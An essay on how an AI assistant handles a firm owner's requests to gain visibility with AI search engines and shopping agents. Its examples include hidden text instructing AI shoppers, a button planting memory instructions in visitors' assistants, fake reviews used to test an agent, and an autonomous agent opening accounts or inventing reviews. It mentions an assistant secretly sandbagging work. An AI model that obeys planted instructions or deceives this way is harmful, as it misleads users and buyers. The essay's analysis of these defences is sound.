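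It should also tell the owner that the ads may not work. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said it was too early to know how AI search engines would treat them. Digiday's *Clients are hungry for AI visibility aids, but buyers are skeptical* reports that some ad buyers were willing to test the format, while others expected AI developers to filter it out. One buyer, Rita Steinberg, said of AI visibility, "I just don’t think you can reliably buy it yet."

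### A version of the website for machines

The owner may want a plain-text version of her site for AI crawlers. Purcell's company turned one on in an afternoon with a setting in Cloudflare, a service that many websites use to deliver their pages and screen their traffic. He thinks publishing the same article in two formats is fine, but he regards marketing text that only machines see as cloaking.

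That is a sensible line for an assistant too. It can generate both versions from the same source, so that a price change appears in both. It should decline to add claims or instructions only to the machine version, and pass on Google and Bing's informal warning about such pages.

The assistant can also write a script that requests each page as a browser and as several crawlers, then compares the results. Lane learned to run such a check with two different tools, because his first led him to believe that Time blocked some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers when Time's security system was apparently rejecting the tool itself. The check is worth running even if the owner never asked for a machine version, because the site might have one anyway that still lists the discontinued plan. Purcell warns that popular WordPress plugins create machine versions by default.

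### The "Summarize with AI" button

The assistant can build a convenient button that opens a visitor's own AI assistant and asks it to summarise the page. The owner also wants the button to make the visitor's assistant remember her firm as a trusted source. The assistant should leave that part out, because the visitor asked only for a summary. The harm could go beyond biased software recommendations. Microsoft (2026) warns that an AI system that trusts a website may also trust comments that strangers post there.

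A harder case is a second button, clearly labelled "Save this product to my assistant's shortlist". It also sends the assistant an instruction, but the visitor chooses to send it. I see no good objection if the button shows her the exact text before sending it and the saved note records only that she is considering the product. If the note also called the firm trustworthy, it would record a judgement she never made.

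### White text and invented customers

Two of the owner's requests are easy to decide. She wants hidden text that tells AI shoppers to prefer her product, and ten forum accounts that pose as satisfied architects. The assistant should decline to write either, even as a draft, because the hidden text is an instruction to the AI and the accounts misrepresent who is speaking.

The assistant can still help her reach the customers she wanted. It can write a visible paragraph about which practices the software suits, with prices and limits, instead of the hidden text. If she worries that a previous agency left hidden instructions on the site, it can search the code and remove any it finds.

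For the forums, the assistant can draft a reply for the founder to post under her own name. Google's policy lists forum comments with keyword-laden links in the signature as link spam, so she should leave such links out. Employees and relatives can take part if they disclose the connection. The disclosure can be as short as "my wife's company's", an example that FTC staff accept.

A busy customer might agree to give a testimonial but ask the firm to write it. FTC staff say a business shouldn't supply the words without a reasonable basis for believing they match the customer's experience. The assistant can therefore ask for the customer's notes, turn them into a short quotation, and have the customer correct and approve it.

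### How to decline part of a request

The owner's requests will often arrive together. In one message, she might ask for a product page, an email to customers and three testimonials from invented architects. The assistant could answer:

"I've written the page and the email. I left out the testimonials because readers would think they came from real customers. If you send me notes from three customers, I can draft quotes for those customers to approve."

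The assistant does the honest part of the work first and tells her what is missing. It explains why in one sentence and doesn't accuse her of anything, since she may have thought of the testimonials as placeholders. The alternative it offers would also show architects that other practices like the software.

Secretly weakening the work would be worse than declining it. If the assistant wrote deliberately dull testimonials and presented them as its best effort, it would deceive the owner and still help her deceive architects. Partial help also has to leave out the harmful part completely, because testimonials from nine invented customers instead of ten would still be deceptive.

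### Testing the firm's own shopping agent

The owner has also built an AI agent that buys software add-ons for her customers, and she wants to know whether hidden text and fake reviews could fool it. The text she needs may look just like the text the assistant declined to write for her website, but here she controls the agent that will read it, and nobody will buy anything because of the test.

The assistant can't easily verify that the agent is hers, so it should start with the same harmless materials as in the retailer's test: a private catalogue, an invented product and a meaningless code word. A dishonest seller would gain very little from these.

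She could reasonably object that an agent can too easily pass or fail the test for the wrong reason. It might print a harmless code word but refuse to make a purchase, or ignore an obvious command but still be misled by a well-written fake review. A better test would measure which product the agent buys. But more realistic test material would also be more useful to someone who replaced the invented product's name with a real one.

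More evidence of the test's purpose would justify more realistic help. An assistant working inside the firm's code can see the agent, the private catalogue and the program that scores the results. An assistant in an isolated chat has only the owner's word, so it should stay with the harmless version and explain how her engineers can adapt it.

### When an agent runs the campaign

So far the owner has read each draft and decided whether to publish it. She might instead give an AI agent a browser, an email account and a budget, and tell it to get the firm mentioned on Reddit. The agent would then choose the steps itself, and its posts might go online without anyone reading them first.

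Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bans opening six accounts to evade detection or get around a platform's safeguards, even if that would be an efficient way to follow that instruction. It also bans artificial likes and comments. The agent should work from one account that names the firm, read each community's rules, and ask the owner before it publishes anything or spends money. She could later let it answer routine questions alone, but it should still get her approval for any new kind of post.

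Under Anthropic's usage policy, an agent that communicates directly with people outside the business must also tell them that it is an AI. If it emails an architecture blogger to propose a review, it should therefore say that it is an AI and name the firm it works for. A founder who reviews the same email and sends it herself is using ordinary drafting help.

If the owner tells the agent to raise the firm's share of AI recommendations and lets it experiment, she should also set limits, such as using only claims from an approved fact sheet and never writing as a customer. Otherwise the agent may settle on invented reviews, which worked well in Jin and colleagues' experiment. If the agent passes work to other agents, it has to pass on those limits.

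Agents also have fewer excuses for getting facts wrong. An assistant in a chat window may have to take the owner's word that the cheapest plan lets customers export drawings, but an agent with a browser can check the pricing page. If the page contradicts her instructions, the agent should stop and ask her which is right.

### When the project arrives in pieces

A client who expects a refusal may divide a deceptive project into innocent-looking requests. She first asks for profiles of five imaginary architects. Marketers often invent typical customers for planning, so the assistant should write the profiles. She then asks how each architect would describe the software, which could be useful for testing an advertisement. Next she asks the assistant to rewrite the descriptions as casual forum posts with a few typos, and finally to write a schedule that spreads the posts over three weeks.

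No single request proves much until near the end, but the evidence adds up. Suppose that one in a hundred clients who ask for such profiles plans to post as the invented people. Suppose also that each later request is four times as likely to come from a dishonest client as from an honest one. After n later requests, the odds that the client is dishonest are:

odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 4ⁿ

The probability rises from 1% to about 4% after the second request, 14% after the third and 39% after the fourth. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each request as separate evidence. In reality, the typing errors should count for more than the descriptions, because someone testing advertising would have little use for errors.

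The assistant can ask a question even when the client is probably honest, because an honest client can easily answer it. When she requests the forum posts, it can ask where they will appear. If she is preparing a training session on spotting fake reviews, it can continue and mark each post as an example. If she says they are for Reddit, it should stop and offer to help her post under the firm's name. If she doesn't answer and asks for the schedule, it should decline that too.

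Part of a deceptive campaign can break the rules even if it contains nothing false. Anthropic's policy forbids users to "contribute to" tools or systems designed for such campaigns, so this includes a posting schedule once it is clear that the schedule is for one. But an assistant that knows only that someone wants to publish five posts in three weeks should make the schedule.

A client can also lie about the purpose or split the request among several assistants. No reply can fully prevent this, but the assistant can make misuse harder by putting "imaginary customer, for planning only" at the top of each profile and writing it in the third person. A dishonest marketer then has to remove the label and rewrite the profile as a personal story, and the profile is still just as useful for honest marketing.
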